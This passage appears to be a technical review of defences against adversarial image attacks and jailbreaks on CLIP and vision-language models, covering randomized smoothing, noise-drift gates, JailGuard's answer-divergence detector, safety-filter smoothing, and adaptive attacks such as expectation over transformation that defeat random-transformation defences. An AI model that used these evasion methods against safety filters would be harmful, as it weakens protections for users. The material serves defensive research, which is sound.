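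This kind of guarantee looks suited to adversarial patches because the size of each change doesn't matter, but here it covers only tiny patches. The road experiment keeps 9,000 of 465,750 camera pixels. A patch of 6 × 6 pixels lowers Q to just under one half, which raises the required lead above 100 points.

The hybrid-smoothing paper applied MMCert's subsampling to the text tokens and image patches of about 100 of its memes. LLaVA-Guard flagged an average of only 12% of the samples when half of the tokens and patches were kept, and 3.3% when a tenth were kept. The insult in a meme often depends on one word and one part of the picture. If each survives half the time, both survive in only a quarter of the samples. LLaVA-Guard also apparently was not trained on subsampled inputs, as MMCert's own models were.

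According to the paper, none of the memes exceeded the threshold τ after subsampling. That can't be true for τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, because the average of 12% is more than two thousand times higher. The count may have used a majority vote instead, which is a much stricter standard than the one applied to hybrid smoothing. MMCert would probably still do badly under the low threshold, because certifying an input against one changed token requires the filter to flag a larger share of samples than the share of tokens that subsampling keeps. If subsampling keeps half the tokens, for example, the filter must flag more than 50% of samples. The averages are well below this requirement at every setting, but some individual memes might meet it.

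## Detecting attacked images by how they react to randomness

Smoothing alters every image, so it lowers accuracy and adds computing time even when nobody is attacking. A gated defence is meant to avoid this by first making a random change to the image, then running the full defence only if the model's response suggests an attack. With CLIP, the defender can measure the response directly in the image embedding. With a VLM that writes text, the defender can compare the answers to several altered copies, which takes far more computation.

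### Drift under weak and strong noise

Drift is the distance between the embedding of an image and the embedding of a randomly altered copy:

$$d(x)=\lVert F(x)-F(T(x))\rVert_2$$

Here F is the image encoder and T is the random alteration. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) divides this distance by the length of the original embedding, so a drift of 0.2 means the embedding has moved by a fifth of its original length.

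They found that attacked images drift unusually little when the noise is weak (at most 4/255 per colour value), and called this "false stability". They argue that this happens because an attack such as projected gradient descent follows the directions in which the embedding reacts most strongly, while random noise barely points in those directions. This explanation is incomplete, because random noise barely points in the sensitive directions of a clean image either.

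Malik and colleagues measured drift over a much wider range of noise levels. They used eight fine-grained datasets, in which CLIP has to distinguish categories such as aircraft models, flower species and textures. They attacked the images with 100 steps of projected gradient descent at a budget of 4/255. Attacked images drifted slightly less than clean ones under weak noise, but much further under strong noise.

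The same reversal occurred with uniform and Gaussian noise, with attack budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and on ImageNet and four variants of it. Strong colour changes and geometric changes also made attacked images drift more than clean ones. Xing and colleagues had already noticed that attacked images drift disproportionately more under stronger noise, but they built their defence on the weak-noise effect.

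### Why attacked images move further

In Malik and colleagues' geometric account, weak noise leaves an attacked image's embedding in the narrow region where the attack put it, while strong noise moves it back to the area that noisy clean images occupy. An attacked image's drift therefore covers most of the distance back to that area, while a clean image's embedding moves only within its own region.

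Their measurements fit this account. As they increased the noise, the embeddings of attacked images moved steadily closer to those of clean images, until they were about as close as the embeddings of clean images with the same noise. If the account is right, drift should also stop working as a signal after adversarial training, which teaches a model to place clean and attacked images close together. In FARE and DeltaCLIP-L, two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, clean and attacked images did drift by almost the same amount at every noise level.

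A defender therefore can't simply add the gate to a hardened model. Xing and colleagues had a similar problem because adversarial training had reduced drift on clean images by orders of magnitude. They instead measured drift with the original CLIP encoder and ran the rest of their defence on the hardened model. This raised FARE's accuracy under a weak attack from 20.0% to 33.9%, but it raised the accuracy of two other hardened models by less than three percentage points. Malik and colleagues did not test whether the same workaround restores the strong-noise signal.

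If drift mainly reflects how far an attack has moved the embedding, it should be less reliable for detecting attacks that move the embedding only a little. The attacks in these experiments pushed the image as far towards a wrong answer as their budget allowed. An attack that stopped as soon as "cat" scored higher than "dog" would probably be harder to detect.

### The gate and the defences behind it

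The gate of Malik and colleagues works as follows:

1. Make one copy of the image with uniform noise of up to 24/255 per colour value.
2. Compute the drift between the image and the copy.
3. If the drift is above 0.85, run a defence. Otherwise, let CLIP label the original image as usual.

If the embeddings have length 1, as they do when CLIP compares them with labels, a drift of 0.85 corresponds to an angle of about 50 degrees.

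They put three defences behind this gate. The simplest adds uniform noise of up to 48/255 and labels the noisy image. Xing and colleagues' test-time counterattack (TTC) changes the pixels slightly to move the embedding as far as possible from its original position. Anchor-guided one-step linear movement (AOM) averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies and moves the original embedding to this average or beyond it.

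TTC and AOM can do a lot of damage to clean images. Moving an embedding is likely to help if an attack has put it in the wrong place, but a clean image's embedding is already in the right place. TTC therefore has its own gate, based on false stability, and counterattacks only if the embedding drifts by less than 0.2 under weak noise.

Across 16 datasets, with an attack budget of 1/255, TTC raised CLIP's accuracy on attacked images from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered clean accuracy only from 61.5% to 59.8%. With a budget of 4/255, Xing and colleagues used five counterattack steps instead of two. Accuracy on attacked images rose from 0.1% to 20.6%, and clean accuracy fell to 56.0%. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 59.7% to 34.0%, so the weak-noise gate evidently let the counterattack damage many clean images.

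### Results with the strong-noise gate

When Malik and colleagues tested TTC on a stronger version of CLIP, its weak-noise gate wrongly flagged more than 25% of clean images. The strong-noise gate flagged just under 10%. The table gives average accuracy over the eight datasets. The number after AOM is the distance moved, where 1.0 would be exactly to the average of the noisy copies:

| Defence | Gate | Clean images | Attacked images | Mean |
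|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 76.1% | 0.01% | 38.1% |
| TTC | none | 21.3% | 70.9% | 46.1% |
| TTC | weak noise | 61.7% | 69.7% | 65.7% |
| TTC | strong noise | 73.2% | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| AOM, 1.2 | none | 58.6% | 71.5% | 65.1% |
| AOM, 1.4 | none | 55.2% | 73.9% | 64.6% |
| AOM, 1.4 | strong noise | 72.9% | 72.6% | 72.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from clean images. Replacing TTC's own gate with the strong-noise gate raised its clean accuracy by 11.5 points and left its accuracy under attack almost unchanged. The mean counts clean and attacked images equally, which would suit few real services.

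The paper's abstract gives AOM's improvement in the mean as 68.4% to 73.2%, but in the detailed results it is from 65.1% at best to 72.8%. The abstract's figures match those for test-time prompt tuning, a different method, so the abstract probably gives the wrong method's figures.

For plain random noise, the gate raised the mean from 63.0% to 66.6%. Without the gate, accuracy on attacked images was 60.5%, which implies a clean accuracy of about 65.5%. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.12 gave nearly the same result as uniform noise of up to 48/255, which has a standard deviation of about 0.11. The strength of the noise therefore seems to matter more than its exact distribution.

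Smoothing can also preserve clean accuracy without a gate. In the same experiments, Malik and colleagues combined CLIP's predictions for several randomly altered views of each image, giving more weight to the reliable ones. This reached 75.4% accuracy on clean images and 61.6% on attacked ones, a mean of 68.5%. A single noisy copy behind a gate did slightly worse. Gating is most valuable for defences such as TTC, which repair attacked images well but damage clean ones.

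The gate also saves computation. AOM normally needs 11 passes through the image encoder, one for the original and ten for the noisy copies. With the gate, a clean image needs two passes, plus ten more in about a tenth of cases, so the average is about three.

### How much depends on the threshold

A higher threshold spares more clean images but misses more attacks. Malik and colleagues tried a range of values and chose 0.85 because it gave the best mean for random noise. They chose it on the same eight datasets used for the main results, so those results are probably slightly optimistic. The gate also helped on ImageNet and its four variants, where it raised TTC's mean from 56.1% to 66.2% and AOM's from 62.1% to 67.6%.

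The threshold has to suit the noise used for the probe. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.12 is about twice as strong as uniform noise of up to 24/255. Probing the images with this Gaussian noise reduced TTC's clean accuracy from 73.2% to 70.5% and left its accuracy under attack about the same.

The gate held up against four kinds of attack, including one that used expectation over transformation, with a mean of at least 70% for both TTC and AOM. But Malik and colleagues computed every attack against undefended CLIP, so none was designed to keep the drift below the threshold. They consider this realistic because attackers can download CLIP but may not know which defence a service uses. They also argue that it suits their method because the gate only detects attacks and leaves the defences behind it unchanged. This second argument is weak because an attacker who gets past the gate faces undefended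 CLIP, where accuracy is 0.01%.

### Comparing the answers of a text-writing model

The drift gate experiments cover only CLIP's choice among fixed labels. For VLMs that write text, *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead compares the model's answers to slightly changed copies of the image. Its premise is that the answers stay nearly the same for a benign image, while an attack works on some copies and fails on others.

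How much the answers disagree depends on the strength of the alterations. Zhao and colleagues observed that, as they added noise to an attacked image, the answer went through a stage that mixed the attacker's text with the correct description. The answers may agree if the alterations are so weak that the attack works on every copy, or so strong that it fails on every copy, so a detector based on disagreement needs alterations of intermediate strength.

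JailGuard has ten image alterations, including flips, cropping, a small black mask, greyscale and colour changes. By default it uses the three that worked best in combination:

1. Make eight copies of the image. For each one, choose at random between blurring it (45% of the time), rotating it by up to 180 degrees (34%) and reducing its number of colour levels (21%).
2. Have the VLM answer the user's question for every copy.
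3. Turn each answer into a vector by averaging the vectors of its words, and compute the cosine similarity between all pairs of answers.
4. For each answer i, divide its eight similarities by their sum. The result Q_i has the form of a probability distribution and describes how the answer relates to all the others.
5. Compare every pair of these distributions, and flag the image if any difference reaches 0.025.

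The measure of difference in step 5 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{8} Q_i(k)\,\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical. JailGuard also flags the image if the model refuses to answer for all eight copies, since the refusals would otherwise look like agreement.

One unusual answer can be enough for JailGuard to flag an image. Suppose seven answers are identical and the eighth has a similarity of 0.8 to each of them. The largest divergence is then about 0.012, and the image passes. If the similarity is 0.7, the largest divergence is about 0.031, and JailGuard flags the image. JailGuard can therefore detect attacks that fail on only one copy, which a majority vote would miss.

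But averaging word vectors gives a single word little weight, so two answers that differ only by a "no" would probably be too similar for the method to flag the image. The method seems better suited to detecting jailbreaks, where the answers may switch between compliance and refusal, than to detecting attacks that change one fact in a description.

### JailGuard's detection rate and false alarms

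Zhang and colleagues tested the image version of JailGuard on MiniGPT-4, with 400 attacks that had already succeeded against the model and 600 benign inputs. Half of the attacks were optimised perturbations and half used text written into the image. JailGuard detected 353 of the 400 attacks (88.25%). The paper doesn't state the false-alarm rate, but the reported precision of 74% implies that JailGuard wrongly flagged about 124 of the 600 benign inputs (21%). ECSO, an earlier method in which the VLM itself judges whether content is harmful, detected 34% of the attacks but, by the same calculation, wrongly flagged 5% of the benign inputs.

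JailGuard's rates may be somewhat better than a new user would get. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold and the mix of alterations using 70% of their data, then reported results for the whole dataset, including that 70%.

Some false alarms come from open-ended questions. A request to suggest names for a chat group has many good answers, so the model gives different ones for different copies even if nobody has tampered with the input. Other false alarms come from mixing types of alteration. The answers may agree across eight blurred copies and across eight rotated ones but differ between the two groups.

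Using more copies doesn't solve this, because a single unusual pair of answers triggers the alarm. Eight copies give 28 pairs, while 32 copies give 496. In a test with 200 image inputs, the detection rate rose from 60% with two copies to 100% with 32. For most alterations, overall accuracy peaked at 6 to 14 copies and then fell, because benign inputs also became more likely to produce one odd answer. With a majority vote, by contrast, extra copies reduce the effect of a few unusual answers.

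JailGuard also adds computation for benign inputs. The model has to answer eight copies of the input before the system decides whether to answer the original, so a benign question takes nine answers in total. Running the eight copies in parallel increased MiniGPT-4's memory use by about 25%. Zhang and colleagues suggest four to six copies where resources are limited.

They tested one adaptive attack, but only on text prompts. The attack inserted harmless sentences full of frequent words so that fewer alterations would fall on the malicious part, and it lowered detection by at most six points. This test doesn't show whether detection would work on images that an attacker has optimised to get similar answers from every copy.

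### How a gate's errors affect accuracy and ASR

Suppose a model answers 80% of clean images correctly, and attacks on it succeed 90% of the time. A defence lowers the attack success rate (ASR) to 20% but also lowers clean accuracy to 60%. The defender puts it behind a gate that wrongly flags 10% of clean images and misses 5% of attacked ones. For 1,000 images of each kind, the results are:

| | Flagged: the defence runs | Not flagged: normal answer | Result |
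|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clean images | 100 false alarms, 60 answered correctly | 900 passed, 720 answered correctly | Clean accuracy 78% |
| 1,000 attacked images | 950 caught, 190 attacks succeed | 50 missed, 45 attacks succeed | ASR 23.5% |

The gate recovers 18 of the 20 points of clean accuracy that the defence would cost if it ran on every image, and raises the ASR by 3.5 points. In general, if F is the share of false alarms and M the share of missed attacks,

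$$\text{clean accuracy}=(1-F)\,A_0+F A_D, \qquad \text{ASR}=(1-M)\,S_D+M S_0$$

where A₀ and S₀ are the clean accuracy and ASR without the defence, and A_D and S_D are the values when the defence runs on every image.

A system can also refuse flagged images instead of repairing them. In the example, clean accuracy would then be 72% and the ASR 4.5%. With JailGuard's error rates, they would be about 63% and 11%. Refusing stops every attack the gate catches, but a user whose clean image is flagged gets no answer.

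The formulas assume that the gate is equally likely to misjudge easy and hard images. If so, the strong-noise gate appears to miss about 2% of attacked images, since adding it lowered TTC's accuracy under attack from 70.9% to 69.6% and AOM's by a similar proportion.

The assumption holds less well for clean images. The formula predicts a clean accuracy of about 71% for TTC behind the strong-noise gate, but the measured value was 73.2%. The gate apparently flagged many images that CLIP would have mislabelled anyway, so the false alarms reduced accuracy less than expected.

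The harm also varied widely between datasets. When Malik and colleagues combined gated TTC with a form of test-time prompt tuning, clean accuracy fell from 55.0% to 43.7% on the satellite images of EuroSAT, but by at most 1.1 points on each of the other seven datasets. The average loss over all eight datasets was 1.7 points, and EuroSAT accounted for about 85% of the total.

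## What is lost on benign images

The loss on EuroSAT is a loss of clean accuracy, because nobody had attacked those satellite images. Some papers on smoothing instead report context recovery, which is how often the defended answer to an attacked image matches the answer to the original. A defence can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a model counts four people in a photograph of five. An attack makes it describe a traffic light, and the defence restores the answer "four". This counts as perfect recovery, although the answer is still wrong. A defence can also restore the gist of attacked holiday photographs while making the model misread unattacked receipts, which a recovery test on photographs would not detect.

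### SmoothVLM's recovery test

Sun and colleagues tested whether the original content could be recovered from images with adversarial patches. The judge, Vicuna-30B, compared the VLM's answer to the original image with its answer after the image was patched and then masked. The distortion rate measures the discrepancy between the two answers, so a low rate means that the original content was recovered. Recovery ranged from 67.3% to 95.0%. If the test used the same 300 attacks as the main experiment, recovery failed for between 15 and 98 images.

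Light masking can stop an attack without restoring the original content of the answer. The distortion rate was highest when SmoothVLM masked only 5% of the pixels. On MiniGPT-4, with light masking and few copies, the distortion rate was much higher than the attack success rate, so many answers contained neither the attacker's text nor the original content. Heavier masking and more copies each lowered the distortion rate, but the tests stopped at 20% masking, and at some point masking must also hide the image content.

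Extra copies can only help up to a limit, because the vote checks for nothing except the attacker's text. Suppose that a masked copy gives the original content with probability r, some other wrong answer with probability w, and the attacker's text the rest of the time. If the attacker's text appears in fewer than half of the copies, a large enough vote will reject it. SmoothVLM then picks one of the remaining answers at random, so

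$$\text{recovery} \to \frac{r}{r+w}$$

With r = 0.6 and w = 0.2, a single copy recovers the content 60% of the time. Using an unlimited number of copies raises this to 75%, so a quarter of the answers are still wrong even though the attack success rate falls to zero.

Whether a description counts as recovered also depends on how much detail the judge expects. In one of the paper's examples, the model first describes a black Mercedes SUV in a parking lot with two other cars nearby. After the patch and the masking, it again mentions a Mercedes but places it on a nearly empty street, with two people and no other vehicles.

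The paper's abstract reports "context recovery of the benign images", but every image in the test carried a patch, and the reference was the model's own earlier answer, which may have been wrong. The result therefore doesn't measure clean accuracy, although the phrase is easy to read that way.

On an unattacked image, practically no answer matches the attacker's target, so the vote is unanimous and SmoothVLM returns the answer to a randomly chosen masked copy. Its clean accuracy should therefore be that of a single masked copy, however many copies the defender uses. In the later tests of adapted versions of SmoothVLM described above, the loss varied by task. Captions of ordinary photographs lost only 1% to 3% of their similarity to human captions, while scores on the more varied MM-Vet questions fell by 10 to 17 points.

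### SmoothGuard on ordinary questions

Su and colleagues measured SmoothGuard's performance on unattacked images with POPE, a set of 9,000 questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". The questions fall into three groups, which ask about random objects, common objects, and objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. The last group is called "adversarial" because of how its questions were chosen, but the images are unaltered.

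At σ = 0.1, SmoothGuard slightly improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results in all three groups and slightly worsened LLaVA-1.5-7B's. Qwen's precision and recall both rose, so its improvement doesn't appear to be just a shift towards "yes" or "no", which would normally raise one and lower the other. Combining ten answers may have corrected some errors on questions where the model was undecided, although the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the noise.

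Su and colleagues tested free-text answers on LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), in which a judge model rates each answer against a reference answer from GPT. Qwen's scores hardly changed, while LLaVA's fell slightly on conversational questions and rose slightly on complex ones. The benchmark has only 60 questions about 24 images, so differences this small are weak evidence of a real change.

Qwen's accuracy on part of POPE's "adversarial" group was best with noise of σ = 0.1 to 0.2 and declined gradually after 0.3. The recommended range of 0.1 to 0.2 also gives up little protection, since stronger noise barely lowered the attack success rate on LLaVA. SmoothGuard's one unaltered copy probably contributes little to these results, since nine noisy copies can easily outvote it.

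### Why yes/no questions are a mild test

A model that can't see the answer to a yes/no question still has a 50% chance of guessing it. If it can answer a share s of the questions from the picture and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

$$s+\frac{1-s}{2}=\frac{1+s}{2}$$

If noise lowers the share of questions a model can answer without guessing from 80% to 60%, its accuracy on yes/no questions falls only from 90% to 80%, because it guesses half of the remaining answers correctly. On open questions, where guessing rarely works, accuracy would fall from 80% to 60%, twice as large a drop.

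Questions about whether an object is present are also easy to answer from a noisy picture. In *RECAP* (2026), Gaussian noise of σ = 0.2 is clearly visible to a person, but the object being asked about can still be identified. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) tested VLMs on photographs of everyday objects and found them fairly robust to many common kinds of image damage, although noise was among the kinds that affected them more. Even when noise hides an object, a model may be able to guess that it is there from the scene, such as a sink in a kitchen.

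Other benchmarks can understate the damage because models can answer many of their questions with little use of the picture. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) measured this by removing the images. On MMBench, a test of perception and reasoning, nine open models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families scored 85% to 91% with the pictures and 44 to 51 points less without them. On MMMU-Pro, which tests expert knowledge, they scored 31% to 42% and lost only 7 to 17 points when the pictures were removed. Noise that destroyed every picture in MMMU-Pro would therefore lower scores only modestly.

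ScienceQA, the test on which RESTA lost two to three points, may have the same weakness. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Gaussian noise left LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on the ScienceQA questions with images almost unchanged (64.9% without noise, 65.6% with it). The model's score on the perception part of MME, a broader benchmark, fell by about 5%, from 1510 to 1432.

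Reports of very small losses are therefore hard to interpret. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes the loss from strong random image transformations on LLaVA as minimal, based on captioning and visual question answering. That is reassuring for a service that describes photographs, but it doesn't show whether the model would still read a bank customer's statements correctly.

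### Text and charts

Noise can have little effect on plain text reading. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) measured the character error rate of models transcribing the script used for Hindi. DeepSeek-OCR's error rate was 3.6% on clean images and 3.4% on noisy ones, but 51.9% at low resolution and 111.8% with blur. (The rate can exceed 100% because it also counts characters the model invents.) Unlimited-OCR's rate rose from 3.2% to 4.2% with noise and to 6.1% with blur, which, unlike noise, merges neighbouring strokes.

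In the same benchmark table as the ScienceQA result, noise lowered LLaVA's accuracy on TextVQA from 58.2% to 56.5%. The undefended score matches LLaVA's standard evaluation, which puts machine-read text from the picture into the prompt, so the model probably didn't have to rely on the noisy image alone. Without that text, the drop might be larger.

The losses are larger when a model has to reason about what it reads, because one misread number can make the answer wrong. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) compared 18 kinds of image damage on 100 such questions, using GPT-5.2 and five open models. They adjusted each kind to the same levels of perceptual difference from the original, which makes the comparison fairer than most. On average, the models' accuracy fell by 11.9% of its clean value with Gaussian noise, 46.1% with pixelation and 44.5% with glass blur, which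 shuffles neighbouring pixels.

The average loss from noise doesn't predict well how much any one model loses, however. On average, two models differed by about 20 percentage points in the share of clean accuracy they kept, which is more than the average loss. In 7 of the 18 steps from one noise level to the next stronger one, a model's accuracy went up, probably because 100 questions are too few to measure small changes. Cheng and colleagues left noise out of their final benchmark. At the worst setting for each model, the 18 systems in that benchmark kept an average of 68% of their clean accuracy on charts, tables and geometry diagrams, but 83% on documents and other text.

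Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025), in *Losing the Plot*, did test charts with noise. They asked three commercial models to find the one false statement about each of 100 charts. Their "minor" and "major" noise are levels 2 and 4 of a standard five-level scale, which in its usual implementation means σ of about 0.12 and 0.26. The number of correct answers was:

| Model | Clean chart | Minor noise | Major noise | Major JPEG compression |
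|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70 | 60 | 59 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 | 74 | 68 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 75 | 67 | 85 |

With the minor noise, which is close to SmoothGuard's default, Gemini gave 13 fewer correct answers and GPT-4o 10 fewer. When charts were blurred, the models' responses sometimes included comments on the poor quality or requests for a better image. With Gaussian noise, the models answered without such comments or requests, so a smoothing defence would count their mistakes in the vote like any other answers.

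These figures are for one noisy image. A vote over several noisy copies can correct mistakes that vary between copies, such as when the noise obscures a label in three out of ten, but it can't recover a thin line that the noise hides in all of them.

### Fine detail, counting and orientation

More capable models may lose more accuracy when images are degraded. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested whether VLMs recognise how text looks, including its font and colour. Gemini 3 Flash was the best of three models on clean images, at 66.7%, but it lost 17.3 points to blur and 10.2 to JPEG compression. Qwen3-VL-8B stayed between 46% and 53% under every kind of damage, including Gaussian noise. The paper attributes this difference to the better model relying on fine details of the letters, while the weaker one uses coarse features that survive. Colour recognition stayed above 90% throughout.

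The chart results fit this pattern, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well above Claude Sonnet 4 on clean charts but one question below it under major noise. Six models across two tests are not much evidence. But most experiments on smoothing use models such as LLaVA-1.5, and if those models cannot pick up fine detail even in clean images, a stronger model will lose more accuracy than they do.

There seems to be no good measurement of how Gaussian noise affects counting. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) randomly changed the colours and sizes of the objects instead of adding noise. Accuracy dropped substantially for some models and hardly at all for others, and colour usually mattered more than size. For spatial questions and mathematics, the best evidence is still InternVL2-8B's MM-Vet scores, described earlier.

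Defences that resize, distort or rotate the image lose more accuracy than those that add noise. On MMBench, the models that Saxena and colleagues tested often lost little accuracy under severe noise and compression, but some resampling and geometric changes lowered it by up to 34 points. Flipping the image vertically did more harm than 39 of the 42 other corruptions did at their highest strength. JailGuard rotates some of its copies of the image by up to 180 degrees, which may be one reason it raises so many false alarms on benign images.

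### A smoothed safety filter

In hybrid smoothing, the text noise can do far more damage than the image noise. The appendix to *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* gives the accuracy of the safety filter LLaVA-Guard after smoothing. Here σ is the image noise and β the probability that the noise replaces a text token:

| Text that receives noise | σ | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 |
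|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appended suffix only | 0 | 100% | 100% | 94.9% | 88.8% |
| | 0.5 | 95.3% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 88.4% |
| | 1.0 | 91.9% | 91.9% | 91.0% | 85.0% |
| Whole caption | 0 | 100% | 75.7% | 32.4% | 3.8% |
| | 0.5 | 91.9% | 74.8% | 33.8% | 2.9% |
| | 1.0 | 88.6% | 68.1% | 32.9% | 2.4% |

At the default β of 0.25, the filter keeps more than 90% of its accuracy if the noise affects only the suffix, but only about a third if it affects the whole caption. Image noise reduces accuracy much less, partly because a denoising step cleans the images before the filter sees them. With β = 0 there is no text noise, so the two halves of the table should agree, but they differ by about three points, probably because they use different sets of inputs. Smaller differences between the halves are therefore not meaningful.

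This "accuracy" seems to be the share of unsafe inputs that the filter still flags. It starts at 100% and falls almost to zero when the noise scrambles the caption. This would make sense if nearly all the inputs are unsafe memes, because the filter no longer recognises a scrambled insult and lets it through. Accuracy would not fall so far on a set with many harmless inputs. The table therefore shows how often noise makes the filter miss unsafe inputs, but not how often it makes the filter block harmless images, which is the loss most users would notice.

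### Running time and total computation

The other loss on benign images is computing time. The table includes the timings that Seferis and colleagues measured for LLaVA 1.6 and those for LLaVA-Guard from the hybrid-smoothing paper. Processor-seconds are the running time multiplied by the number of graphics processors:

| Defence and model | Copies | Hardware | Time per input | Processor-seconds |
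|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothVLM, with Vicuna-30B as judge | 10 | not stated | under 60 s | unknown |
| Noise and a vote, LLaVA 1.6 | 50 | four A100s (40 GB) | about 1.6 s | 6 |
| | 100 | four A100s (40 GB) | 2.8 s | 11 |
| | 1,000 | four A100s (40 GB) | about 38 s | 152 |
| Image-only smoothing, LLaVA-Guard | 10,000 | one H100 | about 156 s | 156 |
| Hybrid smoothing, LLaVA-Guard | 10,000 | one H100 | about 500 s | 500 |

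The models, processors and answer lengths differ between rows, so the rows are not a ranking. LLaVA-Guard takes about as many processor-seconds for ten thousand copies as LLaVA 1.6 takes for one thousand, mainly because LLaVA-Guard replies with a single word and runs on a faster processor.

Latency, the time a user waits, can stay almost constant while the total computation grows. With up to about 50 copies, LLaVA 1.6 took roughly as long as it takes to give one ordinary answer, because the processors generated all the answers in parallel. The extra answers use capacity that would be idle on a quiet server but would serve other people on a busy one. If the four processors can write 50 answers in 1.6 seconds, they can serve about 31 users per second without smoothing, but fewer than one per second with 50 copies for each user. Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that the time saving may not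 hold in production, where a server already groups queries from different users.

Answering a question about several noisy copies of an image also takes more compute than answering it the same number of times about a single image. A server can process a single image once and reuse the result for every answer, but it has to process each noisy copy separately.

A vote on complete answers also delays what the user sees. A chatbot normally displays its answer as it writes, so the first words appear almost at once. With smoothing, it can't show anything until the slowest copy has finished and the judge has compared the answers.

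Sun and colleagues compare SmoothVLM's running time favourably with that of the attack and of Cohen's method. The attack takes about 30 minutes per image on one A100, more than 30 times as long as the defence. But an attacker runs it once to make an image they can use repeatedly, while the defender has to run SmoothVLM on every image that any user uploads. Cohen's method needs 100,000 copies where SmoothVLM needs 10 to 20, but the larger number allows a much stronger guarantee.

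Hybrid certification takes about three times as long as image-only certification because it calculates an image radius for several text budgets. The mathematics adds less than a second, and the rest is the time LLaVA-Guard takes to process the copies. More efficient code reduces the total to about 70% of the default without changing the certificate. A "one-shot" version takes 44 seconds, but it lowers the average certified image radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the average text budget from 1.48 tokens to 1.23. Even 44 seconds is a long time for a filter that has to approve each message before the chatbot can start to answer.

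## Attackers who know the defence

The extra computing time adds little protection if an attacker can prepare an image that works on most of the altered copies. Certificates rule out such an image only within a radius that is usually far smaller than the changes attackers make. Beyond that radius, the evidence for smoothing comes mainly from images that were optimised against the undefended model and were not designed to survive noise.

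### Optimising for the average copy

An attacker who can't predict which random copies the defender will draw may still know the distribution they come from, and can then use expectation over transformation (EOT), the method described above for random image transformations.

EOT is practical because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. At each step, the attacker draws K random transformations T₁ to T_K and estimates the direction in which to change the perturbation δ:

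$$\nabla_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_T\big[\mathcal{L}(f(T(x+\delta),t))\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_\delta\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(T_k(x+\delta),t)\big)$$

With K = 1, the step follows the quirks of a single copy. A larger K gives a steadier direction but takes about K times as much computation.

Voting can then help the attacker, because it makes the more likely outcome even more likely. If EOT raises the share of copies on which an attack works from 5% to 60%, adding copies makes the attack more likely to succeed.

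In the best-known demonstration, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as able to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven worked mainly by giving the attacker missing or misleading gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, which doesn't rely on hiding gradients, and the better of them kept 47% accuracy under attack.

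One of the broken defences randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had tested an attack optimised over a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, which left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over a larger range as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set. Using EOT over the full range of patterns, they reduced accuracy to 0% with a budget of about 8/255. They counted an attack as successful only if it worked on all ten random draws, so a majority vote over those draws would not have helped.

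### An adaptive test on newer models

Few defences for VLMs that generate text have been tested against attackers who know the defence. Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) ran such a test on their own defence, SmoothShift, which slightly blurs an image and then shifts, rotates or rescales it, choosing the operations and their strength at random. The model answers from a single altered image rather than taking a vote over several, so "Smooth" in the name refers to the blurring.

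The design follows from the observation that an attack's strength depends on how its perturbation lines up with the squares into which the encoder cuts an image. In LLaVA-1.5, these squares are 14 pixels wide. Moving an attacked image sideways by three pixels, with the pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the other, greatly weakened the attack. Moving it by 14 pixels weakened the attack much less, because each square kept its contents and only changed position.

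SmoothShift raised accuracy on TextVQA from 10.9% to 42.4% against perturbations of 4/255 optimised on the undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B. Accuracy on clean images fell from 48.6% to 45.8%.

Chen and colleagues then tried two kinds of informed attacker. The first optimised the image for one shift. Its attacks worked best when the defender used the same shift and were generally weaker otherwise. This resembles the 2018 attack on a fixed set of patterns, so it shows only that guessing the defender's setting is a poor strategy.

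The second attacker partly circumvented the defence by using EOT with fresh random settings for every loss calculation. Accuracy generally fell further with more samples per step, but it stayed above that of the undefended model at both 2/255 and 4/255. The undefended model scores only 10.9% at 4/255, so the remaining benefit there could be large or small. If accuracy is still falling as the attacker adds samples, even the lowest measured value may overstate the protection.

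There is less evidence on purification. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* tested five purifiers that need little compute against attacks on confidence scores, but none of the attacks was designed to account for the purifier. The paper therefore treats the measured damage as a minimum.

### SmoothVLM's adaptive test

Sun and colleagues tested random masking against expectation over transformation (EOT), in which an attacker who knows how the masking works optimises a patch to succeed on average over many random masks. The optimisation ran for 8,000 steps, which took about 50 minutes on one A100 GPU. The loss never fell to 0.4, the level a successful attack needs, and the attack success rate was very low.

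The threshold of 0.4 applies to the JIP attack, whose loss measures how far the image's embeddings are from those of a chosen picture. The test therefore shows that this optimisation did not find a patch that still imitates the chosen picture when partly blacked out, though such a patch may still exist.

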